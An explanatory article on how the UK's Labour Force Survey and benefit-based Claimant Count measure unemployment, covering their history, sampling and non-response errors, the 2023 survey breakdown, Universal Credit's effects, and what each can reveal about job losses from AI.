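# Survey and benefit-claim measures of unemployment in the UK, and what their divergence means for measuring job loss from AI

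## The two ways Britain counts the unemployed

The United Kingdom measures unemployment in two ways. The official unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey (LFS), in which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews a large sample of households and classifies people by their recent work and job-seeking. The Claimant Count comes from benefit records and is the number of people who claim benefits principally because they are unemployed. The ONS publishes both every month. The two groups overlap, but each includes people the other leaves out, and the totals have at times moved in opposite directions. Most other developed countries also keep one measure of each kind. Politicians and economists have long argued over which to believe. The argument now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people who want to know whether AI is taking jobs usually look at these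 figures first.

### Employed, unemployed and economically inactive

The LFS uses definitions that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, promotes in all countries. Everyone aged 16 or over has one of three statuses, which Athow (2018) set out for the ONS in *Working 9 to 5*.

A person is employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the previous week or were temporarily away from a job, such as on holiday or off sick. A person is unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within the next two. Someone who has found a job and is waiting to start it within two weeks is also unemployed. Anyone else without a job is economically inactive.

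The one-hour rule covers workers on zero-hours contracts, because interviewers ask about usual hours, not contracted ones. A House of Commons Library guide, *Understanding statistics on employment, unemployment and earnings*, adds that unpaid work in a family business counts too. Critics suspect that the rule inflates the employment figures. Athow replied that people who usually worked fewer than six hours a week made up about 1.5 per cent of those in work in 2018, a little over 400,000 out of 32.4 million, and that their share had fallen since the 1990s. That is a good answer on the size of the total, but a worker whose week shrinks from 35 hours to five still counts as employed, and only the separate figures on hours record the loss.

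The search test excludes far more people. A person who would like a job but has not looked for one in the past month is counted as inactive, as are most students, full-time carers and people with long-term illnesses. In a Lords debate in March 1998, a government spokesman, Lord McIntosh of Haringey, said that about 2 million people wanted work but were not looking for it or could not take up a job (Hansard, 1998). None of them counted as unemployed under the ILO definition. A jobless person who is looking for work does count, whether or not they claim benefits.

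### The unemployment rate

The unemployment rate leaves the inactive out altogether. If E is the number of employed people and U the number of unemployed people, then

unemployment rate = U / (E + U)

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the economically active population, which is the employed plus the unemployed. In a town of 1,000 adults, of whom 570 have jobs, 30 are unemployed and 400 are inactive, the rate is 30 / 600, or 5 per cent. If 20 people lose their jobs and all of them look for work, the rate rises to 50 / 600, or 8.3 per cent. If none of them look for work, it rises only to 30 / 580, or 5.2 per cent.

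The rate for the whole country is calculated in the same way. *Unemployment and jobs*, a guide from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives 34.24 million people in employment and just over 1.88 million unemployed in October to December 2025. Dividing 1.88 million by the total of 36.12 million gives 5.2 per cent, the rate the ONS (2026) published. The rate had fallen to 4.6 per cent by July to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026).

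The employment and inactivity rates, unlike the unemployment rate, are shares of the whole population aged 16 to 64. In late 2025 they stood at 75.0 and 20.8 per cent, so the three headline rates do not add up to 100. Employment and unemployment can also rise together. Full Fact compared June 2024 with late 2025 and found 655,000 more employed people and 403,000 more unemployed people. Both rates had risen because people had moved out of inactivity. The employment rate has since risen further, to 75.4 per cent in July to September 2026, though Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, warned that one quarter does not make a trend.

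### Samples and records, stocks and flows

A survey estimates a total for a whole population from the answers of a sample. In 2018 the ONS was approaching about 90,000 randomly selected people every three months. A different random selection would have given a slightly different estimate, and statisticians call this uncertainty sampling error. It grows as the sample shrinks, so it is worst for small places and small groups. *The Labour Market* (1999), an article in a Scottish economic journal, reports that the LFS put unemployment in Scotland at 182,000 in the last quarter of 1998, with a margin of 22,000 either way. That was 9,000 more than a year before, but the margin was too wide to be sure that unemployment had risen. Surveys can also mislead because the people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree.

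Administrative records have neither problem. The Claimant Count includes every claim, so it can describe a single parliamentary constituency, which a sample survey cannot do, and it comes out sooner. James Denman and Paul McDonald, two government statisticians, added in Labour Market Trends (1996) that records cost less because benefit offices have to keep them anyway. But they pointed out that officials design the benefit system to make payments, not to collect statistics. When ministers change who may claim, or on what terms, the count changes even if the labour market has not. They noted that new benefit rules can affect surveys too, by changing how people behave and answer questions.

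Both British figures are stocks, meaning they count the people in a given situation at one time. A flow is the number who enter or leave that situation over a period. In January 1999 the Scottish Claimant Count was 135,300, only 600 higher than the month before. During that month about 28,000 people joined it and about 29,000 left. The flows are standardised and the stock is seasonally adjusted, so they do not match exactly. At January's rate, the number leaving would equal the whole count in less than five months.

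Job loss is a flow, while the number of unemployed people is a stock. Many people can lose their jobs without raising that number if others find work just as fast. The number can also rise without any extra dismissals if employers hire less, because unemployed people then take longer to find jobs.

### Where the two figures come from

The records are the older source. Denman and McDonald trace monthly figures back to 1881. The figures came first from trade unions that paid benefits to members out of work, and from 1912 from the new national unemployment insurance scheme. An insured worker who lost a job lodged an insurance card at a Labour Exchange, and officials counted the cards. The scheme at first covered about 2¼ million manual workers in a few trades, such as building and shipbuilding, and a 1920 Act raised its coverage to between 11 and 12 million people. After 1948 the count covered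 those who had registered as seeking work, whether or not they could claim benefits.

The present claimant count dates from November 1982. The government had abolished the rule that adult claimants had to register for work at a Jobcentre, after an official review found it wasteful, so the register was no longer a useful measure of unemployment. By 1986 it held only 403,000 jobseekers, while 3.3 million people were claiming benefits. Counting claimants instead lowered the unemployment total by about 190,000, of which 112,000 came from the change in who was covered and 78,000 from more accurate, mostly computerised records. Statisticians have since recalculated the series back to 1971 to allow for such breaks.

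The survey series is younger. Censuses had included a question about unemployment since 1851, but only every ten years. The LFS began in 1973 and ran every two years until 1983, then yearly, then quarterly in Great Britain from 1992. Since 1984 it has used a definition of unemployment from guidelines that the International Conference of Labour Statisticians agreed in Geneva in October 1982. Tim Holt, then director of the ONS, explained in a letter printed in Hansard's *Unemployment figures* (1998) that the aim was consistency with international practice, and that the new definition gave slightly higher estimates than the old British one. The conference's current standard is its *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2023), which amends a 2013 text. The British tests of four weeks' search and two weeks' availability have stayed the same throughout.

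### How the survey became the headline measure

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the monthly unemployment figures in the news counted people claiming benefits, and many people distrusted them. The Unemployment Unit, an outside group, said that 31 changes had altered the count's coverage since 1979, while government statisticians acknowledged only nine significant changes. A Royal Statistical Society working party rejected the charge that government statisticians were fiddling the numbers, but the count was still open to the objection that ministers could alter it by changing the benefit system for other reasons.

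The House of Commons Employment Committee recommended giving the ILO measure more prominence, and in May 1997 the ONS consulted on proposals to do this (Hansard, 1997). On 3 February 1998 the Treasury minister Helen Liddell announced the result. From April, one monthly release would cover the whole labour market, giving the LFS "greater weight than previously" without changing any definitions (Hansard, 1998). Each month, the ONS would publish the survey results as an average of the latest three months. The first new release was due on 22 April 1998, and ONS's *Labour Market Trends* (1998) announced at the same time that the benefit series would officially be called the "count of claimants of unemployment-related benefits", or "claimant count" for short.

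There were two main reasons for the decision. The survey measure was much less sensitive to benefit rules, as *The Labour Market* pointed out, and it allowed comparison with other countries. In a March 1998 letter to an MP, which appears in Hansard's *Employment statistics* (1998), Holt said that every member state of the European Union had to run a labour force survey on ILO definitions. The survey's disadvantages were sampling error and some delay. The April 1998 release was to carry survey estimates for December to February beside a Claimant Count for March. The same lag remained early in 2026, when the ONS published survey estimates for October to December with a Claimant Count for January.

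National news reports and comparisons between countries use the survey rate. People use the Claimant Count when they need figures for a constituency or small area, or for a more recent month. In Parliament, the choice often depends on the point a speaker wants to make, and Full Fact regularly finds that contradictory claims at Prime Minister's Questions come from different datasets. *Labour market and unemployment*, guidance from the Office for Statistics Regulation, recommends reading the LFS alongside the other measures for Scotland and Wales, where samples are small. The ONS now gives the same advice for the whole UK.

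A third, more recent source is the count of payrolled employees, the people whom employers pay through the Pay As You Earn tax system. The tax authority, HMRC, compiles it from reports that employers must send. The count omits most self-employed people and can disagree with the survey. In October, for example, ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) reported that the number of payrolled employees and the unemployment rate had both fallen over the latest quarter.

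### Displacement and AI exposure

Displacement by AI means that people lose jobs or hours, or that employers don't offer jobs they otherwise would have, because AI does the work. Dismissals are the most visible form. A firm that uses AI to handle customer enquiries may dismiss staff, cut their hours, or keep everyone but stop replacing people who leave. In the last case nobody loses a job, but applicants have fewer vacancies to apply for.

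An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Researchers use it to compare employment trends in occupations with high and low scores. A high score does not mean that AI has displaced workers. If AI takes over half of an accountant's tasks, the accountant may take on more clients, or one accountant may replace two. Exposure scores can therefore help researchers decide which occupations to examine, but evidence of job losses must come from other sources, in Britain chiefly the survey, benefit records and payrolls.

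If AI removes jobs, which of these figures would show it, how soon, and could anyone trust the figure?

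## How the Labour Force Survey produces an unemployment rate

The official unemployment rate is estimated from the answers of about 36,000 households. The ONS interviews each of them up to five times, fills some gaps with their earlier answers and weights the results to match the whole population. Errors can enter at every stage, and in 2023 they became so serious that the ONS stopped publishing the figures for several months.

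### One household over a year

Suppose a couple in Leeds live with their 22-year-old son. In February 2026 the ONS picks their address at random, and they agree to take part. They are due to give five interviews, 13 weeks apart, in February, May, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The ONS calls these interviews Waves 1 to 5 in a July 2026 quality article that describes the design. The household leaves the survey after Wave 5.

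New households join every quarter, so each wave makes up about a fifth of the sample, and about 80 per cent of the sample carries over to the next quarter. Only about a fifth remains a year later, when the households that were in Wave 1 have reached Wave 5.

The survey assigns everyone one of the three ILO statuses based on their answers at each interview. The son has a full-time job answering customer enquiries in February and loses it in April. At the May interview, he will count as unemployed if he is looking for a job and free to start one, inactive if he has stopped looking, and still employed if he has found a four-hour bar shift.

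Interviewers also ask about redundancy in the previous three months. The ONS used the answers to estimate that 114,000 people became redundant in May to July 2026, including those who took voluntary redundancy. This is the survey's most direct measure of job loss, but it leaves out people whom employers did not hire.

### Answers from relatives and answers from last time

If the son is out when the interviewer calls, one of his parents can answer for him, which statisticians call a proxy response. The ONS reported in April 2026 that proxies gave 36.5 per cent of responses in October to December 2025. The share was 33.3 per cent at the start of 2012 and peaked at 38.5 per cent in late 2022. It has fallen since face-to-face interviewing resumed at the end of 2023.

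Most proxies are people answering for a partner or parents answering for adult children who live with them. Proxy answers are more common for men, people aged 16 to 24, full-time workers and unemployed people. This makes unemployment harder to measure, because a father probably knows that his son has no job but may not know whether he has applied for one this month, which determines whether the son is counted as unemployed or inactive.

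If nobody in the household answers in May, the ONS can carry forward the answers from February, a form of imputation (filling in missing data). This keeps the sample large and works well for people whose situation has not changed, but the son in Leeds would appear as employed in May, a month after he lost his job. Published totals of LFS responses include these carried-forward cases.

### Weighting to the population

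The people who answer the survey never exactly match the population, so the ONS gives each person a weight, the number of people they represent. The weights make the sample match population totals by age, sex and location. Since October 2020 the ONS has also weighted by housing tenure (whether people own or rent their homes), because the pandemic had changed the mix of households that answered. It also adjusts for lower response in some kinds of neighbourhood, using official measures of deprivation and of the types of people who live in each small area.

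The weights sometimes have to correct a large age imbalance among respondents. The ONS reported in January 2026 that people aged 50 and over made up 60.2 per cent of respondents in Great Britain in July to September 2023, compared with 46.9 per cent in the 2021 census for England and Wales. If the ONS had weighted by age alone, using the census shares, each older respondent would have counted as 0.78 of a person (46.9 / 60.2) and each younger one as 1.33 people (53.1 / 39.8).

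The population totals used to weight the survey can be wrong. Since reweighting the survey in December 2024, the ONS has used population estimates for mid-2022, projected forward. It expects to revise them because the population grew more slowly in the year to mid-2025 than the weights assume. An error in the totals affects the estimated number of unemployed people more than the unemployment rate, because it changes the rate's numerator and denominator in nearly the same proportion. Reweighting also left a break in the detailed series at the start of 2019, though the ONS has modelled the headline series back to 2011 to remove the break there.

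### How large the sampling error is

Even perfect weights would leave some sampling error, which statisticians usually measure with the standard error:

standard error = √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the unemployment rate written as a fraction, n is the number of economically active people in the sample, and deff is the design effect. The design effect is the variance (the square of the standard error) under the survey's actual design, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size, in which every person is drawn separately. With a design effect of 2, 40,000 interviews give an estimate only as precise as 20,000 interviews from a simple random sample.

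Unlike a simple random sample, the LFS interviews whole households, whose members tend to resemble one another, and groups addresses geographically so that interviewers travel less. For a sample drawn in groups of m people, the design effect (the variance relative to that of a simple random sample of the same size) is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike people in the same group are. With groups of two and a ρ of 0.2, it is 1.2. Unequal weights raise it further, and the age weights in the example for 2023 would add about 7 per cent to the variance by themselves. Matching the sample to known population totals reduces the error.

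Statisticians usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the ONS repeated the survey many times with fresh samples, and sampling were the only source of error, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true figure. For May to July 2026 the ONS put the unemployment rate at 4.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 4.6 to 5.2 per cent. It put the number of unemployed people at 1,778,000, plus or minus 95,000. The margin around the 4.6 per cent rate for July to September should be about as wide.

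The formula can also be used to estimate the survey's design effect from its margin of error. A margin of 95,000 is 0.26 per cent of the 36.26 million economically active people, so the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 26,000 economically active people to be that precise. The survey's dataset held 81,193 people in April to June 2026, including carried-forward cases. If about half of them were economically active, the design effect on the unemployment rate is close to 1.5.

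The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group a ninth of the size has a margin three times as wide, other things being equal. In March to May 2026, the margin on the employment rate was 0.33 percentage points for everyone aged 16 and over, but 1.45 points for people aged 18 to 24. Looking for AI's effects on young workers in a few occupations means dividing the sample much further.

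### Measuring a change between quarters

If two quarters had completely separate samples, the errors in both would feed into the difference, and its standard error would be √2, or 1.41, times that of a single quarter. Because most households appear in both, some of the error cancels. A sample that happens to contain too many unemployed people in one quarter will probably contain too many in the next, and the excess drops out when one figure is subtracted from the other. When both quarters have the same standard error, the formula is:

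standard error of the change = standard error of one quarter × √(2(1 − rc))

In this formula, r is the share of the sample that appears in both quarters, and c is the correlation between those people's status at the two interviews. With no overlap, r is 0 and the multiplier is 1.41. With an overlap of 80 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier falls to 1.10.

The published margins for May to July 2026 fit this well:

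| | Estimate | Margin on the level | Margin on the change over a quarter | Margin on the change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 1,778,000 | ±95,000 | ±101,000 | ±132,000 |
| Employed people | 34,478,000 | ±207,000 | ±178,000 | ±286,000 |
| People made redundant | 114,000 | ±22,000 | ±31,000 | ±30,000 |

If each quarter had a separate sample, the margin of error on the quarterly change in unemployment would be about 134,000. The actual margin is 101,000, which implies a correlation of about 0.54 between quarters in the unemployment status of people interviewed in both. Over a year, when only a fifth of the sample is the same, the margin returns almost to 134,000. The overlap helps employment estimates more, because people stay in work longer than they stay unemployed, and the quarterly change in employment is estimated more precisely than its level. The overlap does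 not help redundancy estimates, because someone made redundant in the spring is no more likely than anyone else to be made redundant in the summer. The margin on the quarterly change in redundancies is therefore the full 1.41 times the margin on the level.

These margins limit what a single release can show. Estimated unemployment rose by 11,000 between February to April and May to July 2026, far inside the margin of 101,000. If AI put an extra 50,000 people out of work in one quarter and all of them looked for new jobs, the headline change would still be too small to distinguish from chance. If the same thing happened in four successive quarters and none of those people found work, the total of 200,000 would exceed the yearly margin. The survey would therefore take most of a year to detect a steady loss of jobs at that rate with confidence.

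### Why single months mislead

The ONS also publishes single-month estimates, which can give an earlier warning but are less precise. Each month has about a third of the interviews in a three-month estimate, so its sampling error is about √3, or 1.73, times as large. Based on the May to July figures, the margin of error for a single month is roughly 165,000 people.

Comparisons between consecutive months are less reliable still. The household in Leeds gives interviews in February and May, so it is not in the March or April samples. Consecutive months have no households in common, and the margin of error on the change between them is about 230,000. Samples three months apart, such as February and May, overlap by about 80 per cent, and the margin falls to about 175,000. Both figures are minimums, because the ONS also notes that not every address in the country is eligible for selection in a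 given month. One month may therefore include too many households of a particular type, and only the three-month sample evens this out.

The headline figures avoid most of this by averaging three months, but readers can still misread them. The estimates for May to July and June to August share two months, so the difference between them is one third of the difference between August and May. The ONS therefore compares May to July with February to April, which does not overlap with it.

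### The collapse in response

The sample shrank for years before the survey broke down. The share of selected households that responded fell from 47.6 per cent in June to August 2013 to as little as 14.6 per cent a decade later, according to Thomas (2026), in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* reports a fall from 39 to 13 per cent between 2019 and 2023. Both sets of figures show the response rate falling by about two thirds. Response to household surveys has also fallen in other countries, and the pandemic made the problem worse by stopping face-to-face interviews.

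The number of people in the Labour Force Survey dataset fell from 84,062 in October to December 2019 to 44,238 in July to September 2023. A fall of that size widens the margin of error by almost 40 per cent if nothing else changes. In early 2024 the ONS published a margin of error of 272,000 for the number of people in employment, and the margin is now 207,000.

On 24 October 2023 the ONS released only three stopgap estimates, derived from tax and benefit records, instead of its usual detailed figures. Without data on different groups of people, the Institute for Employment Studies could not produce its regular analysis (*October Labour Market Statistics*, 2023). The ONS resumed publishing the survey estimates in February 2024, but they had lost their status as accredited official statistics, which is given to figures that the statistics regulator has found to meet its standards of trustworthiness,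 quality and value. The ONS labelled them "official statistics in development", its category for statistics still under test.

### When a change in who answers looks like a change in the labour market

A smaller sample makes estimates less precise, but a more serious problem arises if the people who stop answering differ from those who carry on. The resulting non-response bias is approximately:

bias = (1 − R) × (rate among people who answer − rate among people who do not)

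R is the response rate. Sample size is not in the formula, so interviewing more people reduces the bias only if it raises the response rate or makes the two groups more alike.

Suppose a town has 950 people in work and 50 unemployed, a true rate of 5 per cent. At first, 30 per cent of the workers and 40 per cent of the unemployed, who are more often at home, answer the survey. It finds 285 workers and 20 unemployed people, a rate of 6.6 per cent. Then the interviewers make more effort, and 40 per cent of each group answers. The survey now finds 380 workers and 20 unemployed people, a rate of 5 per cent. The unemployment rate seems to have fallen by 1.6 percentage points, although nobody has gained or lost a job.

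Weighting can correct for missing workers if they are, say, mostly young renters, because the ONS knows how many young renters there are. But if workers answer less often than unemployed people of the same age, sex, area and tenure, weighting scales up both groups by the same proportion, and the error remains.

Something like this seems to have happened on a smaller scale during the survey's recovery. In September 2026 the ONS said that recent improvements to the survey had brought in more answers from employed people, so measured employment growth was likely to be temporarily too high. The House of Commons Library reports that survey employment rose by 427,000 between July to September 2025 and the same months of 2026, while payrolled employees fell by 90,000. The ONS planned to publish a study in September 2026 linking survey answers to payroll records, to help measure how much of the growth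 came from changes in the survey.

Weighting falls short more clearly for disability. In the summer of 2025, 23.6 per cent of respondents reported a disability, compared with 15.3 per cent in the 2021 census. The gap existed in 2019, when the survey figure was 19.8 per cent, and it remains after weighting. The ONS has not added disability to the weights, mainly because it lacks a reliable, up-to-date total to weight to. The census may also not be an exact comparison, since its questions differed and the population has changed since 2021.

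People also drop out between interviews, and not at random. Between 2017 and 2025, 37 per cent of employed respondents completed only one wave, and among those who were employed at both their first and last interviews, only 15 per cent completed all five. The people who left early worked longer hours than those who stayed, and those who stayed reported a larger fall in hours between their first and last interviews. Weighting reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, so a small decline in hours is weak evidence that AI is shortening the working week.

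### Recovery, and what it left unrepaired

From late 2023 the ONS brought back face-to-face interviews, paid respondents more, restored a sample boost and recruited interviewers. The number of people in the dataset rose to 80,078 in January to March 2026, which was 35,840 more than at the low point and 3,984 fewer than at the end of 2019. Wave 1 had 8,586 household interviews, close to its earlier 8,963, and Waves 2 to 5 were slightly larger than before.

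The survey's design made the recovery slow to appear in the figures. Better methods introduced in January 2024 at first affected only the households that joined then. It took 15 months for the households already in the survey to finish their five interviews and leave the sample, and 18 months before two quarters with entirely new samples could be compared. The estimates for January to March 2025 were the first to include the full effect, and the ONS advises particular caution with comparisons that involve mid-2023 or 2024.

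The response rate has not recovered as far as the number of responses, partly because the ONS now selects a larger sample. The larger sample improves precision but does much less to reduce bias. Margins of error on the employment and inactivity rates have returned to their pre-pandemic range, though the margin on the unemployment rate is still wider. The age mix of respondents has also improved, with the share aged 50 and over down to 52.3 per cent by the summer of 2025.

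### The staffing error of May 2026

The imaginary household in Leeds had its second interview due in May 2026, when the ONS was short of telephone interviewers. The shortage reduced responses between 3 May and 10 June, mostly in Waves 2 to 5, and some effects lasted until 17 June. In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, ONS directors McKeown and Lambert (2026) blamed a mismatch between workload and available interviewers while the ONS was running two very large household surveys at once. The ONS has admitted that it should have spotted the problem sooner.

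The dataset for March to May still contained about 80,000 people, because carried-forward answers replaced the missing interviews. To estimate the effect, the ONS simulated the same mistake in three earlier periods: March to May 2024, March to May 2025 and February to April 2026. In the last month of each, it randomly selected people from Waves 2 to 5, favouring those who resembled the people most likely to be missing in 2026. It replaced their real answers on employment status and hours with the ones they had given 13 weeks earlier, then recalculated the headline figures and compared them with the published ones. Over 10,000 simulations for each period, the employment, unemployment and inactivity rates moved by no more than 0.03 percentage points on average, and rarely by more than 0.1.

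A second test used the real data for March to May 2026. Statisticians randomly removed about 4,000 carried-forward cases from those the error might have affected, then reweighted the remaining sample. The unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 64 fell from 4.87 to 4.76 per cent, and the employment rate rose from 75.04 to 75.22 per cent. The employment rate for people aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.48 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error for such a small group. The test assumed the affected households were like the rest of the sample, because the ONS could not identify them exactly.

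The ONS concluded that the effect on the headline rates was minimal, and both tests support that conclusion for 2026. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a similar failure during a wave of layoffs, because none of the three simulated periods included a sudden surge in job losses. Carried-forward answers miss every job lost since the last interview, and the ONS noted that their effect depends on how the labour market is changing at the time.

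The effect on hours was more noticeable. Average weekly hours in the simulations differed from the published figures by up to 0.06, probably in part because the missing interviews fell around a bank holiday and half-term, when people work less than in the weeks their old answers described. Across 34.5 million workers, that is about 2 million hours a week, compared with the 8.3 million rise in total hours that the ONS estimated between February to April and May to July 2026. The error also shrank the separate dataset that follows the same people from one quarter to the next, because that dataset leaves out carried-forward cases. Researchers use it to count how many people move from work into unemployment, so the error weakened the survey's record of job loss more than its headline rates.

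### The replacement survey

On 11 August 2026 the ONS told the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, in a letter that LFS figures would move from "official statistics in development" to "official statistics", but that it would not seek to have them accredited again. It wants accreditation for figures from the survey's replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey (TLFS).

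The TLFS has two parts. The TLFS Core is a quarterly survey about work and unemployment that is meant to replace the LFS. The TLFS Plus is an annual survey on a wider range of subjects, including local conditions. It is meant to replace the Annual Population Survey, a larger dataset built partly from LFS interviews. Households answer online first, which the ONS expects will allow a larger sample.

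The ONS has repeatedly delayed the move to the TLFS. It first intended to use TLFS data in its regular figures from autumn 2023, and later considered switching in November 2026. In July 2026 a formal assessment with the survey's main users found, as the ONS had expected, that the TLFS was not ready. McKeown and Lambert set out the new timetable, with a progress check in January 2027, a second full assessment in July 2027 and, if the evidence supports it, a switch in November 2027. April 2026 changes to the TLFS had raised response and reduced the number of half-finished questionnaires, but it was too early to judge their full effect. Running both surveys at once strains both, as the shortage of interviewers in May had shown.

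In its 2026 review, the regulator, the OSR, found that the ONS had published measures for judging whether the TLFS was ready but had not said what quality would be good enough, for example in sample size or the precision of the estimates. The ONS had also not yet published the results of a survey, begun in July 2025, that compares answers to the LFS and the TLFS Core.

That comparison matters for tracking AI's effects over several years. People answering online choose their own descriptions of their job and industry, and the ONS is still working on the accuracy of those classifications. AI exposure scores are assigned to occupations, so a change in how the survey classifies jobs could move people between high-exposure and low-exposure groups without any change in their work. If the switch takes place in November 2027, researchers will need the comparison to separate that effect from a real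 change in employment.

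## How benefit claims become the Claimant Count

The Claimant Count comes from the records of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It adds together everyone who claims Jobseeker's Allowance (JSA), a benefit for people out of work, and those claimants of Universal Credit (UC) who have to look for work. UC is a means-tested benefit for households that began to replace income-based JSA and several other benefits in 2013, and its claimants now make up most of the count. Someone who loses a job enters the count only if they qualify for one of these benefits, claim it and still have a live claim on a particular Thursday of the month.

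### From losing a job to joining the count

Suppose the 22-year-old in Leeds loses his job answering customer enquiries on 20 April 2026, and his 45-year-old team leader loses hers the same day. She has £30,000 in savings, including her redundancy payment, and her husband earns a full-time salary.

Both can claim JSA if they paid enough National Insurance, the contributions that workers make towards state benefits, in roughly the previous two tax years. DWP ignores savings and a partner's income when it awards JSA, but pays it for no more than six months. People under 18 can get it only in rare cases, and people over State Pension age or in full-time education generally cannot get it.

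UC is means-tested and has no contribution test. DWP treats a single adult or a couple as the claiming household, so it ignores the earnings of the young man's parents even though he lives with them. It pays nothing to a household with more than £16,000 in savings, reduces the payment for savings above £6,000, and reduces it further as earnings rise. The age and student rules are broadly the same as for JSA. The young man qualifies, but his team leader's savings rule her out, and her husband's salary would probably do so even without them.

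Eligible people also have to claim before they are counted, and the ONS points out that some choose not to. Someone who expects to start a new job within weeks may not think the paperwork worthwhile.

When someone claims UC, DWP places them in a conditionality group, which determines what they must do in return. *Alternative Claimant Count statistics January 2013 to May 2021* describes the Searching for Work group as people who have no job or very low earnings and must therefore try to find work or better-paid work. Other groups are for claimants who already earn enough, or who are excused from looking because of illness, caring duties or a very young child. Of these groups, the Claimant Count includes only Searching for Work.

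The young man claims UC on 27 April, and DWP puts him in that group. The count date is the second Thursday of each month, which in May 2026 was the 14th. About three weeks later, computers extract every claim that was live on that date. According to the ONS guide to the count's methods, the delay gives jobcentres time to check new claims and complete a full round of fortnightly interviews. The ONS published the May total on 18 June, five weeks after the count date and two months after he lost his job. If he had found another job on 10 May, he would never have appeared in the total, because it leaves out claims that start and end between two count dates.

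### Leaving the count without a job, and staying in it with one

The young man starts working 12 hours a week in a bar. The LFS counts him as employed from his first paid hour, but he stays in the Claimant Count. DWP excuses UC claimants from intensive job search only when their earnings reach the Administrative Earnings Threshold, equivalent to 18 hours a week at the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for adults. JSA claimants, by contrast, must work less than 16 hours a week on average.

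DWP's records can also show a jobless claimant as employed. In DWP's *Alternative Claimant Count statistics* (2020), a guide to a series that modelled the count, a UC claimant counts as in work if any earnings appear in the monthly assessment period that includes the count date. Those earnings can be the final wage from a lost job, paid after the claim began.

The team leader's JSA runs out in October. If she is still looking for work, she will still count as unemployed in the LFS, but she will probably leave the Claimant Count because she cannot move on to UC. She can stay in the count if she keeps signing on for National Insurance credits, which protect her State Pension. The count includes claimants who receive no money, such as people whose payments the jobcentre has stopped as a penalty.

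Claimants can leave the count in other ways without finding work. The young man would leave if he began a full-time course, if DWP decided he was too ill to look for work, or if he simply closed his claim. He could also leave by moving in with a partner who earns enough. Couples have a joint earnings threshold, equivalent to 29 hours a week at the National Living Wage, and if one partner earns that much, DWP requires neither of them to look for work. A jobless person who is looking for work can therefore be left out of the count because of a partner's wages.

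Before UC, the ONS published how many people joined and left the count each month and how long they had been claiming. It stopped publishing these figures because the UC system did not supply suitable data. Without the figures, nobody can tell from a steady total whether new claims have risen.

### The redefinitions of the 1980s and 1990s

Governments changed the rules many times in the 1980s. The switch in November 1982 from counting registered jobseekers to counting claimants had the largest effect, lowering the total by about 190,000. In 1983 the government stopped requiring many men aged 60 and over to sign on, and about 162,000 people left the count. In 1986 statisticians began compiling the figures two weeks later than before to leave out people who had already stopped claiming, which removed about 50,000 more. In 1988 most 16- and 17-year-olds lost their right to unemployment-related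 benefits. In October 1996 JSA replaced Unemployment Benefit and cut the maximum period of contribution-based payments from 12 months to six.

Critics noticed that almost every change lowered the total. The Unemployment Unit published its own, higher figures using the old definition. Government statisticians replied that they had recalculated the earlier figures each time the coverage changed, so a redefinition could not make unemployment appear to fall.

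The ONS still defends the series in this way, by distinguishing definition changes from policy changes. A definition change alters who the benefit covers, as when 16- and 17-year-olds became able to claim in extreme circumstances, and the ONS adjusts the earlier figures to remove the break. A policy change alters how many people meet the existing definition. When the government restricted lone parents' access to Income Support, which did not require them to look for work, many moved on to JSA and into the count. The ONS did not adjust for that, because more people really were claiming a benefit for the unemployed.

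Statisticians' adjustments answer the charge that redefinitions created false falls in the count, at least for the changes they cover. They do not help anyone who uses the count to follow unemployment, because the changes they leave out are often larger. In its guide, the ONS describes a series with no definitional breaks between 1971 and the arrival of Universal Credit in 2013, but acknowledges that policy changes over those years significantly altered its relationship to unemployment.

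### Universal Credit and the Alternative Claimant Count

UC changed the count more than any of these reforms because it extended the duty to look for work. Under the older benefits, people who claimed only help with rent did not have to look for a job, nor did many partners of claimants. Many of them do under UC. People waiting for a Work Capability Assessment, DWP's test of whether an illness prevents someone from working, also joined the count. From April 2015 the count included all UC claimants who had to look for work, even if they already had a low-paid job.

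The count therefore rose wherever UC was introduced. In May 2016, Newcastle became one of the first places where jobcentres took new UC claims from everyone, and its claimant total climbed sharply without a matching decline in the local labour market. The count had already lost its status as a National Statistic, a quality mark since replaced by accreditation, in June 2015. In early 2017 the ONS dropped it from the national labour market bulletin because it could mislead readers. The bulletin now includes it again, as an "official statistic in development".

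DWP responded with the Alternative Claimant Count, which estimated how many people the count would have included if UC had been in force everywhere since January 2013. For each month the calculation was:

alternative count = J + (S − H) + A

J is the number of people on JSA, S is the number in UC's Searching for Work group, and H is the number of those waiting for a Work Capability Assessment. A is the number of "additionals", people still on older benefits who would have had to look for work under UC. They were mainly people out of work who claimed only Housing Benefit, people in households on Child Tax Credit who earned little and were not the main carer of a child, and partners of people on sickness benefits or Income Support who had no illness or caring duties themselves.

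Suppose a town has 900 people on JSA and 300 additionals before UC arrives. The Claimant Count is 900 and the alternative count is 1,200. DWP then moves everyone to UC. Nobody gains or loses a job, but the Searching for Work group now contains all 1,200 people, plus 50 waiting for an assessment. The Claimant Count rises by 39 per cent, to 1,250, while the alternative count stays at 1,200.

To find the additionals, DWP linked records from about ten benefits and tax credits through encrypted National Insurance numbers, and excluded anyone whom illness or caring would have excused from looking for work. DWP produced the series because the ONS did not have some of these records. The weakest assumption was that every additional would have claimed UC. If some would not have, the series overstated claimant unemployment in its early years. DWP also published the series only quarterly, two months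 after the count date, and could revise past figures as the method improved.

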